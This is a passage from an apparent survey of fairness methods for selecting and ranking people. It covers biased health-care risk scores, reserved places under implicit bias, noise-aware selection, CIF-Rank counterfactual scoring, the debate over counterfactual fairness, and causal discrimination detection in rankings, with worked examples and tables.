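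A limit based on shares of the pool would not have detected the problem, because Black patients were already overrepresented, making up 11.9% of the sample and 17.7% of those selected. They needed an even larger share because they were sicker, averaging 1.9 active chronic illnesses, compared with 1.2 for White patients.

### Predicting illness instead

The researchers then trained three models on the same kind of data, each to predict a different outcome, and tested them on patients left out of the training. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

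| Outcome predicted | Black share of those selected | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic illnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Whether the last model is better than the first depends on whether the hospital defines utility as the selected patients' share of costs or their share of illnesses. Switching from predicting cost to predicting illness reduces their share of costs by 27% and increases their share of illnesses by 41%. The illness count may be too low for people who seldom see a doctor, because some of their conditions have not been diagnosed.

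Doctors' judgement corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference is small enough to be due to chance. Choosing those with the worst predicted health would have given 29.2%.

The software's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. By its calculation, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried predicting a combination of cost and health instead, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They were still working on a version for general release when the study came out.

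Checks of this kind have not become routine. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* reports that there is still no agreed quantitative method for testing whether deployed health-care models are biased. Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, write that most corrections have changed the models or their cut-offs, and few have dealt with the underlying data.

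### Utility loss by the true score

The same reversal can happen when a decision-maker keeps a biased score and reserves places. Suppose the true scores of the five applicants in group B are 15% higher than their recorded scores. B1 then has 92 instead of 80, and B2 has 86.25 instead of 75. Reserving two of the four places for B lowers utility by 3.7% when it is measured with recorded scores, but raises it by 2.9% when it is measured with true scores, from 353 for the top four by recorded score to 363.25.

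The gain depends on the size of the bias:

| How far B's true scores exceed the recorded ones | Change in true utility, one reserved place | Two reserved places |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.6% | −3.7% |
| 5% | +0.6% | −1.5% |
| 10% | +1.7% | +0.7% |
| 15% | +2.8% | +2.9% |
| 30% | +6.2% | +9.5% |

Reserving one place raises true utility if the bias is above 2.5%, and reserving two does so if the bias is above 8.4%. At 15%, nearly all of the gain comes from B1, because B2 is only a quarter of a point better than A3.

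### When a reserved place raises true utility

In *Selection Problems in the Presence of Implicit Bias*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) worked out when this happens in general. They studied the Rooney Rule, which the US National Football League adopted in 2002. The rule requires a team hiring a head coach to interview at least one minority candidate, and many companies now use similar rules.

In the model, group A has n applicants and group B has αn, where α is at most 1. Everyone's true value comes from the same power-law distribution, so the model assumes that the groups are equally good. The chance of a value above t is 1/t^(1+δ). Power laws fit outcomes like scientists' citation counts, where a few people are far ahead of the rest, and a smaller δ puts those few further ahead. The committee sees A's values correctly but divides B's by a bias factor β, then chooses the k applicants with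 the highest perceived values.

A reserved place changes the result only if the committee would otherwise have chosen nobody from B. The best member of B then replaces the k-th best member of A. This raises expected utility if:

E[best of B − k-th best of A, given that best of B < β × k-th best of A] > 0

The condition after "given that" matters because the committee's decision is evidence of how good the candidates are. If the committee passed over the best member of B, that person is at most β times as good as the last person chosen from A.

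The calculation is simplest when the bias is so strong that the committee ranks everyone in A above everyone in B. Suppose there are two finalists, and let z be the expected value of the best person in A. The second-best person in A has an expected value of z × δ/(1 + δ), and the best in B has z × α^(1/(1+δ)). Reserving a place therefore helps if:

α > (δ/(1 + δ))^(1+δ)

With δ = 1, B needs more than a quarter as many applicants as A. The best person in a small group can be better than the second-best in a much larger one, because power laws produce large gaps at the top.

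For weaker bias, the condition also depends on β. With two finalists, δ = 1 and c = α/β², it becomes:

√α × [1 − √(c/(1 + c)) × (1 + 1/(2(1 + c)))] > 1/(2(1 + c)^1.5)

The table gives the smallest β at which a reserved place helps in a large pool, calculated from this condition and its version for four finalists.

| Applicants in B per 100 in A | Two finalists | Four finalists |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
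| 50 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| 30 | 8.9 | 1.8 |
| 20 | never | 2.5 |

These biases are large. At a factor of 1.8, the committee sees only about 56% of a B applicant's true value. Reserving one place out of four is safer than reserving one out of two, and Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if a reserved place helps with k finalists, it also helps with k + 1.

Reserving a place is also safer when candidates' quality has an upper limit, as with exam marks. In that case, the researchers prove that with two finalists and groups of equal size, a reserved place raises expected utility in any large enough pool, under almost any form of bias against B.

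Reserved places might also reduce the bias itself. *The Effect of the Rooney Rule on Implicit Bias* (2020) considers this possibility and cites evidence that people's implicit bias can weaken when they meet members of other groups or see a stereotype contradicted.

### Minimums for a whole ranking

Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2020), in *Interventions for Ranking in the Presence of Implicit Bias*, extended the model to ordered lists and overlapping groups. If someone belongs to several groups, their score is multiplied by each group's bias factor. To correct for this, they require every prefix of the list to include a minimum number of people from each group.

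They prove that the right minimums always recover the maximum true utility, however strong the bias is. Dividing all of a group's scores by the same factor leaves the order within the group unchanged, so the bias affects only how the groups are interleaved. Minimums that match the group pattern of the true ranking restore the correct order. In the example with 15% bias, the true order begins A1, B1, A2, B2. If B must have at least one member in the first two places and at least two in the first four, sorting by the biased scores gives that order.

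These minimums depend on the true scores, which nobody knows. But if both groups' true scores come from the same distribution, B's expected share of every prefix equals its share of the pool. The researchers therefore propose a proportional minimum, which the user can set without knowing β. For two groups with evenly distributed scores, they prove that the ranking's expected true utility approaches the maximum as the list gets longer.

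They tested this on the marks of Indian engineering applicants, treating the marks as true and multiplying women's by one half or one quarter to simulate an interviewer's bias. Minimums for women, up to the proportional level, raised the true utility of the top 100 out of 1,000. Without bias, the minimums did little harm unless they were very strict.

### Several biased judges

Committees often have several members' rankings instead of one set of scores. *Subset Selection Based On Multiple Rankings in the Presence of Bias* (Boehmer, Celis and colleagues, 2023) shows that requiring a minimum from the disadvantaged group can still recover a nearly optimal selection, but the number of rankings needed depends on how the committee combines them.

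They compare two voting rules. One counts only each judge's first choice. The other, the Borda count, gives a candidate one point for each person a judge ranks below them. If the judges are biased against group B, they seldom rank its members first, so their first choices contain little information about which members are best. The Borda count uses full rankings, which include each judge's ordering of all B's members.

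In their main model, each judge multiplies the worth of B's members by θ, a number below 1. The number of rankings that guarantees a good result includes a factor of 1/θ² for the Borda count and 1/θ^(2(m−1)) for first choices, where m is the number of candidates. With ten candidates and θ = 0.5, these factors are 4 and 262,144. The researchers also prove that counting first choices can fail with far fewer rankings than this, so the difference is not only due to a weak proof.

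The right minimum is the number of people from B among the truly best k, which the committee does not know in advance. If the judges' unbiased rankings would favour neither group, this number is close to B's proportional share. Boehmer and colleagues also describe a result by Mehrotra and Vishnoi for a different model, in which judges may value different things. In that model, no minimum fixed in advance is guaranteed to achieve even a set fraction of the best possible utility.

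### What if the bias is unknown?

Uncertainty about the size and form of the bias affects reserved places less than it affects corrections to the scores. Among the ten applicants, reserving two places for B is the best choice if B's true scores are anywhere from 14.7% to 26.8% above the recorded ones. It is also best if the test took the same number of points, between 11 and 19, from every member of B. Even a judge who deliberately gives B absurdly low scores does not harm the selection if the order within B is right.

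However, reserved places can go to the wrong people if the ranking within B is wrong. The ranking could be wrong if a test understates the ability of only B's poorer members.

Setting the right minimum also requires an assumption about how the groups' true scores compare. Proportional minimums work in these models because the groups have the same distribution of true scores. In a second test on the Indian data, Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi assumed that the exam itself understated women's ability, and raised women's marks until their average matched men's. Women made up about 25% of applicants, but reserving places for them raised the average true score only if the share reserved was between 11% and 19.4%. Women's marks were less spread out than men's, so fewer women were at the very top even after the correction. In the health-care programme, where Black patients were sicker on average, a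 proportional minimum would have been too low to have any effect.

Kleinberg and Raghavan show how to estimate β from past decisions. Suppose an employer has hired 20 people, one at a time, from pools with equal numbers from A and B, and only four came from B. With δ = 1, the most likely value of β is √(16/4) = 2. But this estimate attributes the whole shortfall to bias, because the model assumes the groups are equally good. Measuring the outcome directly, as Obermeyer and colleagues did, gives better evidence, although few employers have records on the people they turned down.

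### Groups that differ in noise

A score can be right on average for both groups but less precise for one of them. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (Emelianov, Gast and colleagues, 2020) models this by adding random noise to each person's true score, with more noise in one group. The true scores have the same normal distribution in both groups.

If the decision-maker selects fewer than half of the candidates, the group with noisier scores gets more than its share of places, because more of its members have very high scores by luck. The best estimate of someone's true score is therefore closer to the average than the recorded score:

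estimated true score = mean + (recorded score − mean) × V/(V + N)

V is the variance of the true scores and N is the variance of the noise. Suppose true scores have a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 10. B's scores are exact, but A's include noise that also has a standard deviation of 10. A recorded score of 90 in A then indicates a true score of about 80, so a member of B with 85 is the better choice.

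The next table shows the effect of selecting the top 10% from two large groups of equal size.

| Selection rule | Selected from A | Selected from B | Average true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest recorded scores | 13.8% | 6.2% | 83.9 |
| Equal rates | 10% | 10% | 85.0 |
| Highest estimated true scores | 6.2% | 13.8% | 85.3 |

Emelianov and colleagues prove that equal selection rates always give a higher average true score than selecting by recorded scores, unless exactly half the candidates get places, in which case the two rules coincide. The decision-maker doesn't need to know how noisy the scores are to apply equal rates. A weaker rule, under which each group's selection rate must be at least four-fifths of the other's, never lowers the average.

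This argument does not always favour the protected group. If recruiters have little experience of judging its members, the group's scores may be noisier than those of other applicants. Selecting a small share of applicants would then overrepresent the group, and requiring equal selection rates would reduce the number of its members selected.

The result can also change when the selection is only a shortlist. If interviews reveal everyone's true quality, inviting someone with a noisy score carries less risk, because the employer can still turn them down. Equal rates at the shortlist stage still raise the quality of the people hired when the shortlist is only slightly longer than the number of jobs, or when it includes a large share of the applicants. For shortlists between these lengths, equal rates can lower that quality, though by much less than they raise it in the other cases. Emelianov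 and colleagues do not claim that their results hold when scores are both noisy and biased, a combination they accept may be common in practice.

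## CIF-Rank: ranking by counterfactual scores

Causal methods try to estimate the bias in a score and remove it, whereas reserved places can offset the bias even if nobody knows how large it is. *Causal Intersectionality and Fair Ranking* (Yang, Loftus and Stoyanovich, 2021) introduced CIF-Rank, which estimates the score each candidate would have had if everyone belonged to the same group, then ranks candidates by those scores. The decision-maker chooses which effects of group membership to remove, so the same data can produce very different rankings.

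### Causal graphs and structural equations

A causal graph has a point for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. Suppose the ten applicants' scores depend partly on their years of practical experience, and members of B have had fewer chances to gain experience. The graph then has arrows from group to experience, from experience to score, and from group directly to score. The last arrow covers every other way group membership affects the score, such as through a prejudiced marker. Experience is a mediator, a variable that carries part of the effect of one variable on another.

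A structural equation shows how to calculate a variable from its direct causes. Let G be 1 for members of B and 0 for members of A, let X be years of experience, and let Y be the score. The equations might be:

X = 4 − 2G + e

Y = 64 + 5.5X − 5G + u

The error terms e and u cover all other individual differences, such as talent or luck, and average zero in each group. Members of A therefore average four years of experience and a score of 86, while members of B average two years and 70. Of the 16-point gap, 11 points come through the two-year difference in experience, at 5.5 points per year, and the other 5 come directly from group membership.

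The committee has to decide which part of the gap is unfair, because the equations do not determine this. If the committee accepts experience as a legitimate basis for ranking, even though group membership affects it, experience is a resolving mediator and its 11 points stay in the ranking. If the committee considers unequal access to experience part of the injustice, experience is non-resolving and the 11 points are removed as well.

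### Calculating a counterfactual score

CIF-Rank works as follows:

1. Draw the graph and estimate the equations from data.
2. Work out each candidate's error terms, which are the differences between their recorded values and the values the equations predict.
3. Choose a reference group and set everyone's group to it.
4. Recalculate each non-resolving mediator, using the new group and the candidate's own error term. Leave resolving mediators as they are.
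5. Recalculate each score in the same way and sort by the new scores.

Write f for an equation without its error term, and a′ for the reference group. The new score is then:

- if the mediator is non-resolving, Y′ = f_Y(f_X(a′) + e, a′) + u
- if the mediator is resolving, Y′ = f_Y(X, a′) + u

Suppose B1, who scored 80, has three years of experience. That is one more than the average for B, so e is 1. The second equation predicts a score of 75.5, so u is 4.5. If the reference group is A and experience is non-resolving, B1 gets five years of experience and a score of 64 + 27.5 + 4.5 = 96. If experience is resolving, B1 keeps the three years and gets 64 + 16.5 + 4.5 = 85. In each case, every other member of B gains the same number of points as B1.

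| Treatment of experience | Gain for B | Top four | Utility loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-resolving | 16 points | B1, A1, B2, A2 | 3.7% |
| Resolving, explains 11 points | 5 points | A1, A2, A3, B1 | 0.6% |
| Resolving, explains all 16 points | 0 points | A1, A2, A3, A4 | 0% |

In the last row, the committee accepts everything that causes the gap, so there is nothing to remove.

Yang and colleagues set everyone to the most disadvantaged group but call this choice essentially arbitrary. In the example, setting everyone to B would subtract 16 points from members of A instead of adding 16 to members of B, and the order would be the same. The choice could affect the ranking if the effect of group membership varied within a group, for instance with age.

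When the effect does not vary, CIF-Rank gives each group a fixed number of points, like Gale and Marian's bonus points. It bases that number on an estimated causal effect, while Gale and Marian choose theirs to aim for proportional representation. On a US hiring test, correcting for race or sex this way would face the same ban on adjusting scores.

### The definition of a fair ranking

Yang and colleagues call a ranking counterfactually fair if a candidate's chance of getting any given place does not depend on the group the model assigns them to. For every place j and every pair of groups a and a′:

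P(place is j using Y(a) | X = x, A = a) = P(place is j using Y(a′) | X = x, A = a)

Here A is the candidate's recorded group, and Y(a) is the score they would have as a member of group a. The part after the bar means that both sides describe the same person, with the same recorded data. Any resolving mediators keep their recorded values on both sides.

The plain ranking fails this test if experience is non-resolving. B1 comes fifth with 80 points, but would come first with 96 as a member of A. CIF-Rank passes because it gives B1 96 points in both cases. If B1 had belonged to A, the recorded score would already have been 96 and needed no correction.

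The proof that CIF-Rank meets the definition assumes that the causal model is correct and, in particular, that no hidden variable affects both a mediator and the score. If ambitious parents both found their children work experience and coached them for the test, the estimated effect of experience would include some of the benefit of the coaching. Data can sometimes refute such an assumption but cannot generally confirm it, and some effects cannot be calculated from data at all.

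### Intersecting disadvantages

Disadvantages can combine in ways that are more than additive. To allow for this, Yang and colleagues add an interaction term to each equation. With G = 1 for women and R = 1 for Black applicants, the score equation becomes:

Y = β₀ + β₁X + η₁G + η₂R + η₃GR + u

The product GR is 1 only for Black women. Suppose η₁ is −6, η₂ is −5 and η₃ is −3. White women then lose 6 points, Black men lose 5, and Black women lose 14, which is 3 more than the sum of the two separate effects. The model could not represent those extra 3 points without the interaction term. *A Tutorial On Intersectionality in Fair Rankings* (2025) reports that most fair ranking methods still handle one protected attribute at a time.

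A mediator can also be resolving for one attribute and non-resolving for another. A removals company might accept that men lift more than women on average but attribute any racial difference in lifting scores to discrimination. CIF-Rank then recalculates each applicant's lifting score using their own sex and the reference race. A quota for each combination of sex and race can't make this distinction, because it only sets how many people are selected from each group.

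The method can also treat age as a number, although the survey by Stoyanovich and colleagues reported no ranking method that could do this. In a test with 10,000 invented applicants whose lifting ability declined after 45, a quota for race left older applicants at a disadvantage. CIF-Rank removed most of the difference between age groups and reduced utility by at most 1%.

### Hiring for a removals company

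The main simulation had 2,000 invented applicants, of whom 37% were women and 37% were Black. Women had lower lifting scores than men, but race had no effect on lifting. Women and Black applicants also lost points directly because of their gender or race. The researchers treated lifting ability as resolving because US employers may be able to defend such a requirement as a business necessity.

White men made up 40% of the pool and 62–64% of the original top 50, 100 and 200. White women made up 23% of the pool and 6% of those selected. After the correction, the ratio of a group's share of the places to its share of the pool was just over 1 for White men and 1.5 for Black men. Women remained underrepresented because the company still counted lifting ability.

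Oddly, Black men were selected at a much higher rate than White men. Race did not affect lifting in this simulation, so removing its direct effect should have left the two groups with about equal selection rates. Yang and colleagues do not explain the gap, but the correction appears to have been too large.

The earlier version of the paper, *Causal intersectionality for fair ranking*, includes a variant of the simulation in which Black applicants were better at lifting, perhaps because they had more experience of similar work. This advantage hid part of the direct discrimination against them by narrowing the gap in the original scores. CIF-Rank removed the discrimination and kept the advantage, so it raised Black men's share more than in the main simulation. A proportional quota for race would have removed only the visible gap.

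### Prior arrests in the COMPAS data

The COMPAS experiment covered 4,162 Black and White defendants with at least one prior arrest. The researchers ranked them from lowest to highest predicted risk, as if to choose people for release or support, and used the number of prior arrests as the mediator. If arrests are treated as resolving, the correction removes only the direct effects of race and sex on the risk score. If they are treated as non-resolving, it also removes the effect of differences in arrests, on the view that the arrests themselves reflect discrimination.

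| Group | Share of pool | Share of original top 500, 1,000 and 1,500 |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 25% | 33–38% |
| Black men | 59% | 46–49% |
| White women | 6% | 7–8% |
| Black women | 10% | 8–10% |

When arrests were treated as a non-resolving mediator, the top 500 contained only Black defendants. In the top 1,000 and top 1,500, every group's share was close to its share of the pool. When arrests were treated as a resolving mediator, the top 500 included White women but no White men.

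These extreme results are probably due to the coarse COMPAS scores, which also caused problems for Gale and Marian's bonus points. CIF-Rank shifts every score in a group by the same amount, so even a small correction puts every Black defendant at the lowest risk level ahead of every White defendant at that level. Both corrected rankings were less proportional than the original as measured by rKL, which is based on group shares in successive prefixes.

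Choosing between the two treatments requires a judgement about policing that cannot be made from the ranking data. Yang and colleagues put the burden of proof on whoever wants to treat a mediator as resolving, because doing so leaves more of the existing disparity in place.

### Medical visits and utility losses

The 2020 version also ranked 15,675 people from a US survey of medical spending to choose who should get extra help. The score counted visits for care and nights in hospital. White women had the highest selection rate in the original ranking and Black women the lowest. The correction made the rates more equal and selected many more Black women.

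Age affected the score but was not a mediator, because race and sex do not change a person's age. The model instead fitted a separate age curve for each combination of race and sex, so the corrections varied with age and could change the order within a group. In each of the four groups, the lowest-scoring person in the corrected top 200 scored less than a third as high as the highest-scoring person left out.

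| Experiment | Treatment of the mediator | Utility loss |
|---|---|---|
| Removals company, 2021 version | Resolving | at most 1% |
| Removals company, 2020 version | Resolving | 3–4% |
| COMPAS | Resolving | 3–8% |
| COMPAS | Non-resolving | 3–10% |
| Medical survey | No mediator | 13.6–18.8% |

The percentages are hard to compare. Scores for the removals company run from about −3 to 3, so their zero point is arbitrary. In the medical survey, scores range from 0 to 500 and drop sharply after the first 20 people, so replacing anyone near the top lowers the total a lot.

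If the number of visits understates Black patients' needs, as cost did in the study by Obermeyer and colleagues, part of the measured loss in the medical survey is not real. The correction may also be too small, because it makes the groups equal at each age even if Black patients are sicker, as they were in that study.

### New candidates and different occupations

CIF-Rank can also prepare data for learning to rank. The developer corrects the training scores and any non-resolving mediators, then trains a model on the corrected data. The model can rank new candidates on their original data or on data corrected in the same way, which requires their group labels.

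Yang and colleagues tested both options with ListNet, the method DELTR extends. The table shows average precision, which measures how well the top of the predicted list matches the top of the true one.

| Data and mediator | No correction | Only training data corrected | Both corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removals company, non-resolving | 77% | 27% | 91% |
| Removals company, resolving | 77% | 68% | 83% |
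| COMPAS, non-resolving | 63% | 50% | 74% |
| COMPAS, resolving | 63% | 58% | 79% |

Precision always fell when the new candidates' data was left uncorrected, and it fell most when the correction was large. A model trained to rank corrected lifting scores treats a new applicant's uncorrected score as if it had already been corrected.

Rus, de Rijke and Yates (2023), in *Counterfactual Representations for Intersectional Fair Ranking in Recruitment*, looked more closely at ranking new candidates without group labels. They used online biographies of people in 28 occupations and scored each one by how closely its text matched the job title. The scoring tool is known to reproduce stereotypes, so they used it to represent a biased recruiter. The groups combined sex with nationality, which the researchers inferred from names.

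A single causal model for all occupations failed. European men were the only group whose share of any top ten clearly rose. Their average score across all occupations was low because many of them scored low in occupations where women from Africa, Asia and Latin America dominated the top. The model therefore gave European men extra points even in occupations where they were already ahead.

Separate models for each occupation, or a model with occupation as a variable, worked better, but not always. Among dentists, European men rose from 6% to 26% of the top ten, close to the target of 25% for each of the four groups. Women's share of the top ten rose from 4% to 12% among software engineers but fell from 10% to 6% among accountants.

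Rus and colleagues then trained a model on the corrected data and used it on new candidates' original data. They found that at least one underrepresented group got a better share in 11 of the 28 occupations, but in others, the groups that already dominated gained more places. Training on corrected data did not reduce accuracy, but an employer could not rely on it to make every shortlist fairer.

### Is counterfactual fairness just demographic parity?

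Counterfactual fairness originally applied to predictions about one person at a time. *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017), which Loftus co-wrote, requires a person's prediction to have the same distribution whichever group the causal model assigns them to. Its appendix calls this requirement a "counterfactual analog" of demographic parity, which requires predictions to have the same distribution in every group.

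Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argue in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that the two criteria are almost the same. They point out that in the usual causal models, a counterfactually fair prediction depends only on background factors, such as talent, that group membership does not affect. These factors have the same distribution in every group, so the predictions do too, which means that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity.

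For the other direction, they start with any predictions that satisfy parity and define the background factor to be the prediction itself. Group membership does not affect this factor, so changing someone's group leaves their prediction unchanged, which meets the formal definition of counterfactual fairness.

If they are right, a committee could skip the causal graph. One of their simple methods puts everyone on a common scale by measuring how many standard deviations each score is from its group's mean. For the ten applicants, its top four are A1, B1, B2 and A2, the same people CIF-Rank selects when experience is non-resolving. The other uses percentiles within each group, as Feldman and colleagues do.

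Rosenblatt and Witter compared these methods with three causal ones on law students' first-year grades. The table leaves out the weakest causal method, which ignored race and sex.

| Method | Prediction error | Detectable difference between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model with race and sex | 0.881 | Yes |
| Causal, based on error terms | 0.908 | Yes |
| Standard deviations from the group mean | 0.919 | No |
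| Percentile within the group | 0.921 | No |
| Causal, based on an estimated hidden factor | 0.936 | No |

They conclude that the simple methods beat the causal ones on fairness, accuracy and speed. On these data, however, the causal method closest to CIF-Rank, which is based on error terms, was more accurate than both simple methods, though its results were less equal between groups.

Silva (2024), who co-wrote the 2017 paper, replies in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*. He accepts that counterfactual fairness implies parity in the simplest graph, where group membership affects the features and there are no other complications. This does not necessarily hold in other graphs, or when some routes from group to score are acceptable. In the example with a resolving mediator, for instance, experience explains 11 points, so CIF-Rank gives B only 5 and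 the groups' mean scores still differ by 11.

Silva entirely rejects the argument in the other direction. Calling a prediction a background factor does not make it a cause of anything, so it gives no information about what would have happened to a person in another group. His counterexample uses two normally distributed scores for each person, one for each possible group. Their correlation ρ measures how far someone who does well in one group would also do well in the other. Nobody in the data belongs to both groups, so ρ cannot be determined from the observations.

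B1 is 1.36 standard deviations above the mean for B. The simple method assumes B1 would be equally far above the mean in A, with a score of about 94. That is correct if ρ is 1, but B1's expected score in A is about 90 if ρ is 0.5 and 86 if ρ is 0. Predictions that satisfy parity can therefore be counterfactually unfair to individuals, and even an experiment could not detect this unfairness.

The same point weakens CIF-Rank's guarantee. When the method applies B1's error terms to group A, it assumes that whatever set B1 apart in B would have had the same effect in A. Silva accepts that parity and counterfactual fairness can coincide under such strong assumptions.

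The disagreement is about whether the analyst may choose any causal model. Rosenblatt and Witter say that they build one to suit the predictions, and they acknowledge that parity does not guarantee counterfactual fairness if someone else has already fixed the model. Silva's objection is therefore convincing if the model is supposed to describe how the scores arose. But Rosenblatt and Witter's argument shows that a claim of counterfactual fairness means little unless someone checks the model behind it.

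The causal graph makes the most difference to the ranking when some mediator is resolving. If none is, CIF-Rank mostly equalizes the groups' average scores, and simpler methods do nearly the same without a graph.

Rosenblatt and Witter also object that causal methods change the order of people within a group, which they consider hard to justify to those affected. Silva replies that large changes in order are normal in such noisy data. CIF-Rank keeps the order within a group when it adds the same number of points to everyone's score in that group.

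Silva also acknowledges that a counterfactual score does not predict what will happen to the person. A student whose score was low because of a disadvantage may face the same disadvantage at university and be more likely to drop out. Silva suggests that institutions should share this risk, for example by making it easy to transfer to another course, rather than reject the student because of it.

### Can race be a cause?

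CIF-Rank estimates what a person's data would look like if they had belonged to another race. Some researchers consider this counterfactual meaningless. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) summarises one version of the objection as "no causation without manipulation", meaning that race cannot be a causal variable because nobody can change a person's race.

A stronger version of this objection concerns what race is. According to the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), Kohler-Hausmann argues that such counterfactuals reduce race to its outward signs, such as skin colour. If being Black in the United States partly consists of living with a certain history and certain treatment by others, an analyst cannot change someone's race in a model and keep the rest of their life the same. Hu and colleagues make a related objection to causal graphs, which assume that an analyst can change one variable's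 equation without affecting the others. This assumption may be false for a social category.

A common reply is to study perceived race instead, for example by changing the name on a CV, as Gao and colleagues did when they tested language models. In *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021), Kasirzadeh and Smart reject this as a convenient assumption and insist that researchers first specify what the categories are. The reply also covers only part of what CIF-Rank needs. Changing the name can reveal prejudice in whoever assesses the CV, but not how many years of experience the applicant would have had if their race were different.

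Silva calls the objection a "zombie" argument. He argues that race having many aspects does not show that none of them can be a cause. He quotes a remark that many statisticians who deny that race and sex can be causes have worked for the Educational Testing Service, which has an interest in saying that neither affects anyone's SAT score. The remark is about their motives and does not answer the argument about social categories.

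Yang and colleagues respond more cautiously, treating the model as a simplified approximation that can help people agree on what is fair and warning against using it to rubber-stamp a decision. The objection applies to the claim that 96 is the score B1 would have had as a member of A. Even if that claim is wrong, adding 16 points to every score in B still makes the averages equal.

Researchers still use such counterfactuals. *FairLogue* (2026), a toolkit for checking clinical models, estimates how prediction errors would differ if patients had been randomly assigned to other combinations of groups, and compares the result with a simulated fair model.

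Two of CIF-Rank's three authors have since looked for an alternative. In *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024), Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich accept that a change of race may not fit the usual causal formalism. For example, the census categories of race, ethnicity and birthplace are partly defined by one another, so a model cannot easily change one alone.

Bynum and colleagues propose using backtracking counterfactuals. They keep a person's group fixed and ask what else would have had to be different for the outcome to change. For example, if an employer hires everyone from the majority group but only qualified people from the minority, an unqualified applicant has to become qualified only if they are from the minority. Comparing the opportunities open to each person and the effort they would need to get the job can reveal discrimination without asking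 what anyone would be like as a member of another race. However, it does not give the employer corrected scores to rank people by.

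## Causal graphs from past rankings: finding and removing discrimination

CIF-Rank starts from candidates' scores, but sometimes the only record of a past decision is the ranking itself. Wu, Zhang and Wu address this case in *On Discrimination Discovery and Removal in Ranked Data using Causal Graph*. Their method estimates a score for each person from their rank, then uses a causal graph to measure how much the protected attribute affected that score. If the effect exceeds a threshold, a second algorithm adjusts the scores and re-ranks everyone.

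### Why equal shares can mislead

Wu and colleagues argue for a causal method with an example of ten job applicants, five from a favoured race and five from a disadvantaged one. One ranker adds up marks for education and the interview. The disadvantaged applicants have better marks and take the first four places, so their share of the top is well above their half of the pool. A second ranker adds two points to the same marks for applicants of the favoured race. It discriminates openly but mixes the groups more evenly.

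A measure of proportions such as rKL would therefore rate the discriminatory ranking as fairer. Both rankings would pass FA\*IR, which only checks for too few protected candidates. The groups are only roughly mixed, since the paper marks the applicants in the first two places as disadvantaged, but the argument does not depend on exact parity.

### From places to scores

A place in a ranking is awkward to model because it depends on everyone else's place. The method replaces places with scores from a Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that person i ranks above person j is:

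p(i, j) = exp(s(i)) / (exp(s(i)) + exp(s(j)))

A one-point gap gives the higher scorer a 73% chance of ranking above the other person, and a two-point gap gives an 88% chance. The algorithm searches for the scores that make the observed ranking most likely.

These scores contain less information than the originals because they depend only on places. A4 and B1 would get the same gap whether B1 had scored 80 or 78. In a single ranking, the higher-placed person wins every comparison, so the model's fit keeps improving as the scores move further apart and never reaches a best value. The result therefore depends on when the fitting stops. The model also determines only the differences between scores, so their zero point is arbitrary.

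### Building the graph

The PC algorithm then learns the causal graph from the data. It links every pair of variables, removes a link if the two variables are independent when others are held fixed, and then works out the direction of as many of the remaining links as it can. The attributes are categories and the score is a number, so they need different independence tests. Wu and colleagues also assume that nothing in the graph affects the protected attribute and that the score affects nothing else.

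The method estimates a table of probabilities for each attribute given its direct causes. For the score, it fits a separate normal distribution to each profile, a combination of group and other attributes that directly affect the score. More attributes mean more profiles, with fewer people in each.

### Direct and indirect effects

The direct effect of group membership travels along the arrow from group to score. The indirect effect travels along paths through "redlining" attributes, such as a postcode, which the analyst considers an unacceptable basis for ranking. They play the same role as non-resolving mediators in CIF-Rank. If every indirect path passes through such an attribute, the effects are:

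direct effect = sum over q of (mean score of A with q − mean score of B with q) × share of B with q

indirect effect = sum over q of mean score of B with q × (share of A with q − share of B with q)

Here q is a combination of values of the score's other direct causes. The direct effect compares people who differ only in group. For the indirect effect, B is still scored as B but has the attributes of A.

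Suppose a large pool follows the equations from the CIF-Rank example, and everyone has either one or five years of experience, with 75% of A and 25% of B having five. Members of A score 5 points more than equally experienced members of B, so the direct effect is 5 points. Within B, the extra four years add 22 points. If B had the same distribution of experience as A, another half of B would gain those 22 points. This would raise B's average score by 11 points, which is the indirect effect.

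### The threshold

The detection algorithm, FDetect, divides each effect by the favoured group's average score and reports discrimination if the result exceeds a threshold τ. It also runs the same test with the groups reversed. Wu and colleagues set τ at 0.05, the level at which Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission considers a gender pay gap significant.

In the example, the direct effect is 5/86, or 5.8%, so FDetect reports direct discrimination. If everyone's score were 20 points higher, the effect would be 5/106, or 4.7%, and FDetect would not report it. Bradley–Terry scores, unlike pay, have no natural zero, so the verdict can depend on an arbitrary choice of where to set it.

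### Repairing the ranking

The repair algorithm, FRank, changes each profile's average score as little as possible while keeping the direct and indirect effects at or below the threshold in both directions. It adds or subtracts the same number of points for everyone with the same profile, then sorts people by their new scores.

These conditions can have a perverse result. The table applies them to the example with a threshold of zero, assuming scores vary equally within each profile.

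| | A before | B before | A after | B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five years of experience | 91.5 | 86.5 | 91.5 | 75.5 |
| One year of experience | 69.5 | 64.5 | 69.5 | 75.5 |
| Whole group | 86.0 | 70.0 | 86.0 | 75.5 |

The indirect effect of favouring A depends only on how much experience raises scores within B. The smallest change that removes this effect is to give all members of B the same average score, whatever their experience. Experienced members of B then lose 11 points, and their gap with equally experienced members of A grows from 5 points to 16. The ranking still meets the conditions, because they set only an upper limit on effects and allow strongly negative ones. Limiting the size of all four effects, whether positive or negative, would prevent this.

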